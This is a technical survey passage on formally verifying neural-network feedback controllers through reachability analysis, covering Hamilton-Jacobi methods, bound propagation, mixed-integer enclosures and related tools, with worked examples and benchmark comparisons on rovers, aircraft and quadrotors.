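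The task was to prove that the car reaches the goal from every starting state. A cell that can lead back to itself blocks such a proof, so these cells were split repeatedly, resulting in 341,523 cells. The smallest were at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley, and on a stretch of hillside where the engine barely overcomes gravity.

They compared three ways of finding the actions that the policy might choose in each cell, all on a single CPU.

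| Method | Time | Actions found, summed over all cells |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 173 s | 344,126 |
| ReluVal | 73 s | 344,127 |
| Reluplex | 57,360 s | 344,130 |

Sampling missed one action in one cell, which is enough to make the analysis unsound. Reluplex reported three extra actions because its numerical tolerance included states just outside the cells. ReluVal, which repeatedly tightens interval bounds, gave the right answer in just over a minute, while Reluplex took 16 hours. The totals imply that more than 99% of the cells had only one possible action, so most of the looseness probably came from the size of the cells.

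The reachable set started with every cell and shrank until it contained only the goal, which proved the property. This stage took a couple of seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer then added a disturbance to the engine's push, which has a strength of 1. The proof held for disturbances up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car still reached the goal for any disturbance below 0.5.

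They also applied the method to a simplified aircraft collision avoidance system, which tells a pilot to climb or descend. The analysis used 3.65 million cells, 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 CPU-hours. It proved that the aircraft avoids a level-flying intruder if the pilot obeys at once and accelerates within assumed limits. With a delay of up to three seconds, the proof failed, because the pilot could still be following an old instruction when the system reversed it. Preventing the system from reversing more than once restored the proof.

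The running times are now mostly outdated, since a verifier on a GPU can bound a hundred million boxes in half an hour. This makes it practical to combine controller bounds on a grid of states with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a much older method from control theory.

### The value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number, called its value, that measures how close the system will come to the obstacle, instead of only marking the state as reachable or not.

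To define it, we first need a function l(x) that is positive outside the obstacle and zero or negative inside. The usual choice is the signed distance to the obstacle's edge. For an obstacle from −0.7 to −0.3, this is l(x) = |x + 0.5| − 0.2.

The value of a state is the lowest l that the system reaches between now and the end of a chosen time horizon. In the one-dimensional example, the policy moves the system from state 0 to state −1 and keeps it there. Since l is 0.3 at both states, the value of state 0 is 0.3, which is the closest the system comes to the obstacle.

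If the value is zero or negative, the system enters the obstacle at some point, even if it leaves again later. The unsafe set is therefore the region where the value is zero or negative, known as the backward reachable tube. It includes the obstacle and all states that lead there within the horizon, whereas a backprojection set covers one particular number of steps.

The standard theory treats the problem as a game, with no fixed policy. One player chooses the control to maximize the value, and the other chooses a disturbance, such as wind, to minimize it. The value is then the closest approach when both play optimally, so a positive value means that some control strategy keeps the system safe under any permitted disturbance.

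In discrete time, we can compute the value backward from the end of the horizon:

V(x now) = min{ l(x), best u and worst d of V(next state) }

The closest approach is either the current distance or the closest approach from the next state onward, whichever is smaller.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually works in continuous time, with motion given by a rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u, d). The same calculation then becomes a partial differential equation:

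min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V } = 0, with V = l at the end of the horizon

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the value rises fastest, and ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is the best such rate the control can achieve under the worst disturbance. The term l − V ensures that the value never exceeds the current distance. Where the value is below that distance, the other term is zero, so the value stays constant along the trajectory when the control and disturbance both act optimally.

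### Replacing the policy with its bounds

A fixed policy π sets the control at each state x to π(x), so the Hamiltonian becomes the minimum over d of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d). If the controller received the exact state, we could compute this minimum at each grid point by running the network once, without a verifier. But real controllers use state estimates, and one true state can produce many different estimates.

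Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle this with a framework called RoVer-CoRe. They assume that the estimate differs from the true state by at most a known amount in each coordinate. The possible estimates then form a box around the true state, and bounding the policy over this box gives lower and upper limits on each control input. These limits define a box of control inputs, U(x). The Hamiltonian is replaced by

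H_low(x, ∇V) = min over u in U(x), min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

This analysis assumes the most harmful control that the bounds allow, whereas in the standard game the control is chosen to keep the system safe.

In the running example, suppose the true state is 0 and the estimate can be off by up to 0.5. The estimate then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. On this interval, the second neuron is always on and the policy outputs values from −1 to −0.5. CROWN's bounds happen to be exact here, so U(0) = [−1, −0.5].

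The next state can therefore be anywhere from −1 to −0.5. At −0.5, in the middle of the obstacle, l is −0.2, so the value of state 0 drops from 0.3 to −0.2 and the state becomes unsafe. The policy can actually drive the system into the obstacle, because it outputs −0.5 when the estimate is −0.5.

Suppose the motion is ẋ = u and the value rises by 2 for each unit moved to the left, so ∇V = −2. With an exact estimate, the policy outputs −1 and the Hamiltonian is 2. The worst control input in U(0) is −0.5, which gives H_low = 1. The policy's real output always lies in U(x), so H_low never exceeds the true Hamiltonian.

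The Hamiltonian is the rate at which the value grows as the calculation moves backward in time, so a lower Hamiltonian gives a lower value. The unsafe set can then only get larger, which keeps the method sound if the equation is solved exactly. For this step, Lin and colleagues cite *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, in which Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) prove the result for a different lower bound, built from recorded trajectories. The same reasoning applies here because the real controller's behaviour is one of the options open to the worst-case control, and giving it more options can't raise the value.

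If the dynamics are affine in u, the minimum can be found without a solver by setting each control input to the worse of its two limits, as in Reach-LP. With one control input and a continuous policy, tight limits include only values the policy can produce, but with several inputs, the box U(x) can include combinations that the policy never produces. Lin and colleagues suggest a tighter convex shape as a possible remedy.

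As with partitioning, the limits on u can differ from one state to the next. The box around each state doesn't grow with the reachable set, because it only has to cover the error in the estimate.

### The rover study

Lin and colleagues tested RoVer-CoRe on a simulated rover based on a NASA concept for driving across the Moon at night. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and the error in this estimate grows in the dark. They assume the error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction and 0.02 radians per second in heading, and that switching on the headlights resets it to zero.

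The rover drives at 1 metre per second around several obstacles. Its policy is a neural network trained to imitate model predictive control. The grid covers two position coordinates, the heading and the time since the lights were last on. Each has 100 points, which makes 100 million boxes. On one GPU, α,β-CROWN bounded the policy on all the boxes in about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took about 20 seconds.

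The unsafe sets for the neural network were consistently larger than those for the original controller, whose control limits came from listing its outputs on a grid. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to both imperfect imitation and loose bounds. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes, so it doesn't show how much tighter bounds would help.

Random simulations of the original controller, with 10,000 runs from every grid state, missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found. More runs would probably not have helped much, because the estimates had already settled after 1,000 runs per state. A collision may require errors that repeatedly push the rover the wrong way, which independent random errors rarely do.

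The results also gave a rule for saving energy. For each state, the value function shows how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might enter a state that is unsafe even with the lights on. In simulations from starting states that had previously led to collisions, a rover that switched on its lights in time stayed safe.

In another test, an aircraft followed the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, but the control law was a short formula, so Lin and colleagues could calculate the worst error without bounding a network. They certified the controller for error limits that covered 99.68% of the errors on a set of test images, so the certificate doesn't apply to the other 0.32%.

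### The comparison with NNV 2.0

Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a widely used toolbox that moves sets through the network and the equations of motion. They ran both on the same rover, which was controlled by a ReLU policy with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and had to avoid one round obstacle of radius 1 metre. The estimate of the rover's position could be off by 0.5 metres in each direction, and the estimate of its heading by 0.1 radians.

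For NNV, the obstacle was divided into 100 slices by heading. NNV ran the motion backward in time from each slice and enclosed the resulting set in a box after every step. RoVer-CoRe used a grid of 100³ points. The volumes below are in square metres times radians. The last column is a further calculation that excludes the obstacle's volume, about 19.7, which is part of both unsafe sets.

| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
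|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

RoVer-CoRe's unsafe sets were 1.86 to 3.17 times smaller. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a GPU, including 17 seconds to compute the network bounds, while NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores.

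Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, which a fixed grid avoids because it never encloses the whole set in a simple shape. The last column doesn't support that explanation very well. Without the obstacle, NNV's unsafe region is already four times as large as RoVer-CoRe's after half a second, and the ratio then stays roughly constant. The published ratio grows mainly because the obstacle makes up most of RoVer-CoRe's volume at first and a much smaller share later.

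The boxes explain part of the gap. When NNV moved each piece separately without enclosing it in a box, the ratio at one second fell from 2.38 to 2.04, but the number of pieces grew so quickly that longer horizons were impractical. The volumes also come with different guarantees, because NNV's set is built to contain every unsafe state, while RoVer-CoRe's grid and numerical solver can each miss some.

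### States between the grid points

RoVer-CoRe computes U(x) at the grid points, but the real system's state is almost always between them. Suppose the running example has grid points every 0.5 and the estimate can again be off by 0.5. The state −0.25, halfway between two grid points, can produce an estimate of −0.75. The policy then outputs −0.25, which is outside U(0) = [−1, −0.5].

Interpolating between neighbouring grid points doesn't always fix this. With grid points at −0.75 and −0.25, the upper limits on u are 0 and −0.25, so interpolation gives a limit of −0.125 at −0.5. But at −0.5, an estimate of −1 makes the policy output 0, which exceeds that limit.

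The gaps matter most when the estimate is accurate. If the error is zero, each box shrinks to a single point, and the bounds are only samples of the policy. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 would then miss the narrow spike added to the example policy at the start of the report, as simulation did.

This applies to the rover just after it switches off its lights. Its grid points are about 0.2 metres apart along the course and 0.063 radians apart in heading. Neighbouring boxes meet only when the error is at least half the spacing. The error reaches that size after about one second for position along the course and 1.6 seconds for heading. Until then, the rover's estimates can fall outside all the boxes. In the comparison with NNV, the errors were large enough for the boxes to overlap, but a state between grid points could still produce outputs outside the limits at its nearest grid point.

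Widening each box by half the grid spacing in every coordinate makes the bounds hold for every true state in the cell. In the example with a spacing of 0.5, the box around 0 becomes [−0.75, 0.75], and U widens from [−1, −0.5] to [−1, −0.25]. This is the cell method of Julian and Kochenderfer with the estimate error added. It needs no extra boxes, but the bounds are somewhat looser.

### Error in the numerical solution

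Even with valid bounds for every state, the computed value function is an approximation, because a solver stores the value at grid points and estimates the gradient from differences between neighbours. The solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) uses six neighbouring cells in each dimension, adds a smoothing term called Lax–Friedrichs dissipation, and works backward in time in small steps.

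Representing an obstacle on a grid can introduce errors before the solver takes its first step. For example, suppose a thin obstacle extends from 0.2 to 0.3, between grid points at 0 and 0.5. Both points are 0.2 away from it, so the grid stores 0.2 at each. Interpolation then also gives 0.2 at 0.25, which is inside the obstacle and has a true value of −0.05.

According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), schemes that are monotone, consistent and stable approach the true solution as the grid spacing and time step shrink to zero. A scheme is monotone if raising a stored value never lowers a value computed from it. High-order schemes are generally not monotone, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover them directly. Convergence in the limit also doesn't establish how large the error is on a particular grid, or whether the error makes the unsafe set too large or too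 small.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is hard to predict when a grid is fine enough. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) state in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that sets from the usual solvers aren't guaranteed to be over-approximations or under-approximations. Lin and colleagues call their rover result conservative but sound. That description holds for the inequality between the Hamiltonians, but a proof about the rover would also need a bound on the solver's error.

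Tabbara and colleagues obtain a guarantee by bounding the value over whole cells. For each cell they take l at the centre and subtract the most it could fall within the cell. They then apply the discrete-time recursion to the worst possible successor:

V_low(cell) = min{ lowest l in the cell, best action's worst V_low over its successors }

In the thin-obstacle example, the cells around 0 and 0.5 extend 0.25 to each side, so the lowest possible l in both is −0.05 and the method marks both as possibly unsafe. The method uses the best action because it is designed to find a good controller. To check a fixed policy instead, we could replace the best action with the worst action within the policy's bounds for the cell. This would combine the value function with the cell method and remain sound.

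On a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, the new method took under three seconds with 120³ cells, compared with 8,046 seconds for a standard Hamilton-Jacobi solver with a horizon of 25 seconds. The problems weren't identical, because the new method works in discrete time and covers an unlimited horizon. It also checks the state only at the sampling times, 0.3 seconds apart in that test, so it doesn't rule out a collision between them.

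Solanki and colleagues take a different route. They train a neural network to represent the value function, then use an automated reasoning tool to prove that it nearly satisfies the equation everywhere. If its error at the end of the horizon is at most ε₁, and the equation is off by at most ε₂ everywhere, the true value at time t differs from the network's by at most

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t),

where T is the end of the horizon. With ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.02 and two seconds left, the margin is 0.05, so treating every state with a value of 0.05 or less as unsafe gives a sound result. The worked example in the paper has only two state variables. *ConDR* (2026) trains the value network to err on the side of declaring states unsafe, which makes missed dangers less likely, though training towards this goal doesn't prove that the network has met it.

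In all the grid methods, the number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A six-dimensional quadrotor would need 100⁶ grid points, and bounding a policy on them would take around seven months at the rover study's rate of about 18 microseconds per box. Tabbara and colleagues split only the cells they couldn't classify, but on a five-dimensional vehicle model, their method still ran out of memory after classifying only 11.5% of the state space.

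### Bounding the state estimator at run time

In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) use the same methods while the system is running. They consider systems in which a neural network estimates the state from measurements such as camera images, and an attacker may alter every measurement by up to a known amount. They point out that the closed-loop model RoVer-CoRe uses is hard to obtain for complicated control systems, so GUARDIAN checks each command just before the system carries it out instead of verifying the controller in advance.

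The value function comes from the standard game, in which the control helps, so computing it doesn't involve a neural network. At each time step, GUARDIAN then does the following:

1. CROWN bounds the estimator's output over all measurements that the attacker could have altered into the one received.
2. The filter widens these bounds by the estimator's known error, which gives a box that contains the true state.
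3. If the proposed command leads to a non-negative value from every state in the box, under every permitted disturbance, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command with the best worst-case value.

In the running example with the obstacle [−0.7, −0.3], suppose the box bounds the state between 0.5 and 1. The policy would output −1, which could move the state to −0.5, inside the obstacle. If control inputs from −1 to 1 are allowed, the filter outputs 1 instead and moves the system away from the obstacle.

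CROWN has to bound the network only for the measurement that arrives, so millions of boxes are unnecessary. In a simulation of an aircraft on a runway, with images of 8 × 16 pixels, the computation for each step took about 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, within the time step of 0.1 seconds. Altered images steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but with the filter it stayed on, as did 100,000 simulated trajectories consistent with the measurements.

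For a short stretch, the box of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge, so no command could guarantee safety for every state in it. The filter steered as hard as possible to the right, which moved all of them in the safe direction. The proof of safety assumes that there is a single control input and that, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control is safe for all the possible states. It also requires the box to be small enough, which can be checked only at run time because it depends on the measurement.

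GUARDIAN can therefore protect a system with an unverified controller, but engineers can't know before deployment that its conditions will always hold. Its value function also comes from a grid solver, so the filter is subject to the numerical error described above.

RoVer-CoRe takes the width of the estimate error as an input, while GUARDIAN recalculates it for each measurement. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) instead includes the estimate and its uncertainty in the state of the Hamilton-Jacobi problem, so the analysis can account for how the uncertainty will change as the robot moves. With three estimated coordinates, this adds six state variables, too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez represent the value function with a neural network. Their guarantee is probabilistic and applies to each moment separately, so a 99% chance of being safe at each instant doesn't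 imply a 99% chance of completing the journey safely.

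## Nonlinear dynamics and methods that bound the whole loop

The linear programs in the forward and backward analyses rely on the equation x' = Ax + Bu + c, which many vehicles don't follow. A car that drives with speed v in direction θ has the position

p' = p + δ·v·cos θ

after a time step of length δ. This equation contains a cosine and a product of two state variables. The bounds on the policy are still valid, because they depend only on the network and the box, but the program that uses them is no longer linear.

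Nonlinearity affects soundness as well as speed, because a local search on a nonlinear program can stop too early. For example, a search for the maximum of x² between −1 and 2 that starts at −0.5 and moves uphill stops at −1 and returns 1, although the maximum is 4. An analysis that used 1 as the upper limit would leave out states that the system can reach. Hamilton-Jacobi methods accept nonlinear equations directly, but their grids limit them to a few state variables.

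### Enclosing the motion between straight pieces

OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, encloses the equations of motion in much the same way as the triangle relaxation encloses a neuron. As *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* describes it, OVERT first rewrites each coordinate of the next state using only affine functions and nonlinear functions of one variable. It then encloses each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. Products need rewriting first. One way is

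vw = [(v + w)² − (v − w)²]/4,

which leaves only squares.

For example, the line y = −x joins the ends of the curve y = x² on [−1, 0] and lies up to 0.25 above it. Two shorter lines that meet on the curve at x = −0.5 reduce the maximum error to 0.0625. Halving the pieces again would reduce it by another factor of four.

The upper bound needs a binary variable. Each of its two lines lies above the curve only on its own piece, so imposing both everywhere would exclude states that can occur. The binary variable selects the line for the current x, which makes the program a mixed-integer linear program. The lower bound doesn't need one for x², because a tangent lies below the whole curve.

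Since the program already has binary variables, it can also include the policy's exact mixed-integer encoding. BReach-MILP, the nonlinear method in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, uses this encoding and follows the same three steps as the linear version. It bounds the dynamics over the operating region to compute the backreachable box, then bounds them again over that box and adds the policy encoding.

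BReach-MILP keeps the policy exact, so the looseness in its bounds comes from relaxing the dynamics, whereas the linear methods relax only the policy. BReach-MILP requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, so it can't handle tanh or sigmoid policies directly.

On a ground robot with nonlinear motion, the backward sets exposed a fault in the policy where the heading wraps around. Headings of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but as network inputs they are at opposite ends of the range, so the network can give very different commands for them. Simulations can easily miss a fault confined to a narrow band of headings, whereas a backward analysis covers every heading from which the robot might hit the obstacle.

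### Refining the enclosures: DRiPy

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* uses polyhedral enclosures, which bound a function of several variables directly. The method places a grid over the box and records a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It then divides the grid into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates between the recorded values.

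The paper's backward algorithm, DRiPy, applies DRIP's refinement loop to these enclosures and stops after ten passes or when the volume barely changes.

The paper compares DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the multi-step version of the earlier method, on three systems: a cart stabilised by a rotating weight (TORA, four states), a unicycle model of a car (four states), and a rotating rigid body (six states). For each system, the table shows the volume of the set after five backward steps with the smallest of three policies.

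| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.144 in 1.1 s | 0.167 in 1.6 s | 0.042 in 5.2 s |
| Unicycle | 1,840 in 5,501 s | 151 in 61 s | 40 in 1,898 s |
| Rigid body | 373,000 in 1,872 s | 25,700 in 78 s | 125 in 1,166 s |

DRiPy's set for the rigid body is almost 3,000 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's, partly because HyBReach-MILP often reached the 900-second limit on each solver call. A solver that stops early still returns a proven bound on the optimum, so the result is sound but can be very loose. HyBReach-MILP also had to use a coarser enclosure on the rigid body to finish at all. On TORA, where every method finished quickly, HyBReach-MILP's sets were slightly tighter than DRiPy's without refinement, so DRiPy's gain there came entirely from the refinement loop.

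Goals require under-approximations, and the paper compares its algorithms for computing them with an earlier method, BURNS. On TORA, BURNS found sets almost twice as large as the best new algorithm's but took about four times as long. On the unicycle and the rigid body, BURNS found no set with positive volume, while the new algorithms did. The new algorithms sample only within the over-approximation, which is much smaller than the whole operating domain, but the best of them still took about an hour and a half on the rigid body.

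### Meeting in the middle: FABRIC

FABRIC's mix of forward and backward steps can also prove that a system reaches a goal. The proof requires the last forward set to lie inside the under-approximation that the backward analysis computed from the goal. Checking that the system avoids an obstacle requires a separate backward run, whereas one forward-only run can check both properties.

| System, smallest policy | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, obstacle |
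|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 20 steps | 2.0 s | 10.9 s | 6.4 s |
| Unicycle, 50 steps | 1,303 s | 281 s | 292 s |
| Rigid body, 10 steps | 6,980 s | 8,365 s | 4,001 s |

On the unicycle, the two FABRIC runs together took less than half as long as the forward run. With the largest policy, the forward run took 3.7 times as long as the two combined. On the rigid body, the FABRIC runs took almost twice as long as the forward run. FABRIC helps on some long, difficult problems, but these tests don't show how to predict which ones. The paper leaves the choice of how to divide the steps to future work.

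An earlier paper, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, outlines the same strategy without experiments. It defines the backward set only as the states that must reach the target, which suits a goal but not an obstacle. Its optimisation problem, however, includes the states that may reach the target, because the solver can choose the disturbance.

### Bounding the next state directly

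The other remedy drops the separate control constraint. We write the next state as one function of the current state,

x' = f(x, π(x)),

and run back-substitution through the motion and the policy together. The multiplications, cosines and neurons become nodes in one computation graph, and each nonlinear node gets an affine lower and upper bound.

We can see what this gains by keeping the policy from the one-dimensional example but changing the motion to x' = x² − u. On the box [−1, 0], the policy outputs u = −x − 1, so the next state is x² + x + 1, which lies between 0.75 and 1. If we bound the two parts separately, x² lies between 0 and 1 and u between −1 and 0, so we can only conclude that the next state lies between 0 and 2.

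Now enclose x² between two lines:

−x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ −x

Subtracting u adds x + 1 to both sides. The x terms cancel, leaving exactly 0.75 ≤ x' ≤ 1. The state and the control input stay correlated because both remain functions of the same x.

An affine control constraint would give the same answer here because the policy is affine on this box. The joint calculation has an advantage when the policy has unstable neurons, because their slopes can be chosen to tighten the bounds on x' instead of those on u. This made a large difference in the forward analysis. Joint bounds can also cover several time steps, so x'' remains a function of the original x.

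The drawback is that bounds on x' are valid only for one set of equations. An engineer who changes the vehicle's mass, the drag coefficient or the time step must compute them again, but can reuse bounds on u over a box because those depend only on the policy.

### Branch and bound on the closed loop

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues combine this approach with branch and bound in an algorithm called CLIPPER. CLIPPER starts from the same polyhedral enclosures as FABRIC but replaces each one with a single pair of affine bounds, so it doesn't need binary variables.

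CLIPPER finds these bounds by shifting lines of a chosen slope, like the earlier method for tanh and sigmoid. Because the enclosure is piecewise linear, checking the grid points is enough. For x² on [−1, 0], take grid points at −1, −0.5 and 0. The upper values can be x² itself (1, 0.25 and 0). The lower values must be 0.0625 less, because straight lines between points on the curve would lie above it. With a slope of −1, the shifted lines are

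−x − 0.3125 ≤ x² ≤ −x,

and the next state in the example lies between 0.6875 and 1. The grid costs 0.0625 in tightness compared with the exact tangent. CLIPPER tunes the slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for neurons.

If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either a neuron or a state coordinate. It can split the state at any time step, not only at the start. After splitting a later state, it recomputes the boxes for the remaining steps for each half. To choose a split, it uses gradients to estimate which one would improve the final bound most. In a test with 96 pieces, splitting later states as well as the starting set made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15 to 25% more time.

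Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural network controllers. OvertPoly is the closest comparison among the methods based on linear constraints because it puts the same kind of enclosure into a mixed-integer program. CORA is a toolbox that represents sets as zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that can tilt with the motion. The table includes all eight problems whose specification holds.

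| Problem | States | Hidden neurons | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 60 s |
| TORA | 4 | 300 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 79 s | 3,941 s | 13 s |
| Rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3.5 s | unsupported | no proof |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 128 | 865 s | unsupported | 265 s |
| Navigation, robust policy | 4 | 128 | 106 s | unsupported | 7.4 s |
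| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | no proof | unsupported | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | no proof | unsupported | no proof |

Of the 12 problems, four have a false specification, so the tools could only compute reachable sets for them. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight, more than any other tool in the comparison. One of the four with a false specification, a 12-state airplane, took CLIPPER 14.6 seconds. CLIPPER was far faster than OvertPoly, but it also used a GPU. The policies in this table that OvertPoly doesn't support use tanh or sigmoid.

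CORA often gave tighter sets than CLIPPER and was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's boxes, which fit poorly when a turning vehicle rotates the set. On the navigation problem, both tools verified the policy trained for robustness faster than the standard one, CLIPPER by a factor of eight and CORA by a factor of 36.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems. The unicycle's policy has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, so most of the looseness came from the equations of motion, and tighter bounds on the policy would have helped little. But the starting sets are small. The unicycle's position, for example, varies by only 0.05 in each direction. A larger starting set would make more neurons unstable, and the policy's bounds could then matter more.

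Large networks are hard to bound over many control steps. Akinwande and colleagues also consider an emergency braking system whose convolutional network processes generated camera images. An earlier analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak joined several control steps into one network and bounded it with α,β-CROWN, but it could join at most three steps and left 38.7% of the state cells undecided. Some of these cells can be shown to be safe without bounding the network. The brakes can't push the car forward, and drag slows it even if the controller never brakes, so a car that is far enough away and slow enough will stop in time whatever the network outputs.

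### CROWN inside Taylor models

A box discards the relationships between state variables after every step. A Taylor model keeps some of them by describing the set as a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. In the simplest version, the state is

x = c + Az + r,

where each coordinate of z lies between −1 and 1 and r lies in a small box. Every later quantity is also a function of z, so related terms can cancel.

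In the original one-dimensional example, the box [−1, 0] becomes x = −0.5 + 0.5z. The policy's output is u = −0.5 − 0.5z, and adding the two gives x' = −1 exactly. If a tool converts both to intervals before adding them, the result is [−2, 0].

Earlier tools made this conversion before running CROWN. Shen and Chou (2026) avoid it in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* with a tool called DiffReach. DiffReach puts the formula for x in front of the network as an extra layer and runs CROWN with z and r as inputs. It also requires CROWN's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope, so the output is again a linear function of z plus an interval.

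The shared slope can loosen the bounds. On the box [−2, 2], one way to satisfy the requirement is to give each neuron parallel lines, which leads to

−0.25x − 1.5 ≤ u ≤ −0.25x + 0.25.

The next states then lie in [−3, 1.75]. Separate slopes gave the exact set, [−2, 1].

For continuous motion, DiffReach bounds the policy once per control interval, holds the command constant, and encloses the motion during the interval with Taylor models. On a quadrotor, Shen and Chou found that DiffReach gave much tighter sets than immrax, a GPU tool based on intervals, in a similar time. immrax returned infinite volumes in up to 95% of cases. In a discrete-time test with a neural network as the model of the motion, running CROWN through all ten steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach but took about 100 times as long. Shen and Chou don't compare DiffReach with a method that uses linear programs.

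The largest test had six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, many more than in the other studies. Computing the reachable sets for 100 time steps took 0.20 seconds. In the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by dense sampling. The description of this test mentions no neural controller, so it is mainly evidence that the method scales to larger systems of equations of motion.

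Long runs with a neural controller were harder to bound. On a single quadrotor, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the sampled volume at the normal horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of runs that ended with infinite sets. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces lowered the ratio of 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24%.

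Because the whole calculation is differentiable, Shen and Chou can also train a policy to keep its reachable sets small. This training made the sets substantially tighter, with only a slight loss in tracking accuracy. They also use DiffReach inside a planner that ran about ten times per second on a real robot arm.

### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

A linear Taylor model describes a convex set, so it has the same problem as a box when a robot may pass an obstacle on either side. Hybrid zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ, where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds variables ζ that must be exactly −1 or 1, along with linear equations:

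x = c + Gξ + Hζ, with Mξ + Nζ = d

For example, x = 1.5 + 0.5ξ + ζ describes two separate intervals, [0, 1] when ζ = −1 and [2, 3] when ζ = 1.

The graph of a ReLU over an interval consists of two line segments, so one binary variable can describe it exactly. Applying linear dynamics only multiplies the matrices that describe the set, and intersecting the set with a target adds equations, so only the final check for overlap needs a solver.

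Zhang, Zhang and Xu used this form for the exact backward sets described earlier. Their pendulum sets are exact only for the neural network that models the pendulum's motion, so a guarantee for the pendulum itself would also need a bound on that network's modeling error.

### Polynomial activations: BernBRS

Albool and Shoukry avoid the ReLU's corner by using networks with polynomial activation functions. They write each polynomial in Bernstein form, as a sum of fixed curves multiplied by coefficients. The smallest and largest coefficients always bound the polynomial's range. For example, the coefficients of z² on [−1, 1] are 1, −1 and 1, so its range lies within [−1, 1]. On [−1, 0], the coefficients are 1, 0 and 0, which give the exact range, [0, 1].

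BernBRS computes backward sets by alternating between two passes. The forward pass bounds the output with parallel lines at each neuron. The backward pass uses the target to narrow the neurons' ranges. For example, if reaching the target requires a neuron's output to be at least 0.5 and its activation function never decreases, its input must be at least the value at which the function reaches 0.5. The network doesn't need to have an inverse, because the backward pass only removes values that can't lead to the target.

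When BernBRS still can't decide a region from the bounds, it splits the region. Because the lines bounding each neuron are parallel, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output is exactly the sum of the gaps at the individual neurons, each multiplied by that neuron's effect on the output. BernBRS can therefore compute each neuron's contribution to the output gap before choosing where to split.

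Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS with a CROWN method adapted from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. In 108 tests on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, the CROWN method never found an under-approximation, and its over-approximation was the entire input box in 105 tests. BernBRS found a useful set in most of the tests, though on some of the larger networks it certified less than 5% of the true set. The classifiers' inputs have 784 or 3,072 coordinates, so a method that splits only the input box is unlikely to succeed. A controller with four or six states would be a fairer test for the CROWN method.

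The closed-loop test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 states and six control inputs. Albool and Shoukry approximated its dynamics linearly along a recorded run, then merged this approximation and the policy into a single network with two layers per time step. With 20 steps, or one second, the network had 40 layers. BernBRS certified some starting states as leading to a fall and others as avoiding one. These certificates apply only to the linear approximation, which differs from the simulator by an unknown amount, especially when the robot's feet touch or leave the ground.

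### What size of system each approach handles

The table gives the most demanding closed-loop result for each approach. It doesn't rank the approaches, because their horizons, starting sets and guarantees differ.

| Approach | Motion | Policy | Most demanding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program with enclosed motion (DRiPy, FABRIC) | nonlinear | ReLU | 6 states, 10 steps, about 1 to 3 hours per property |
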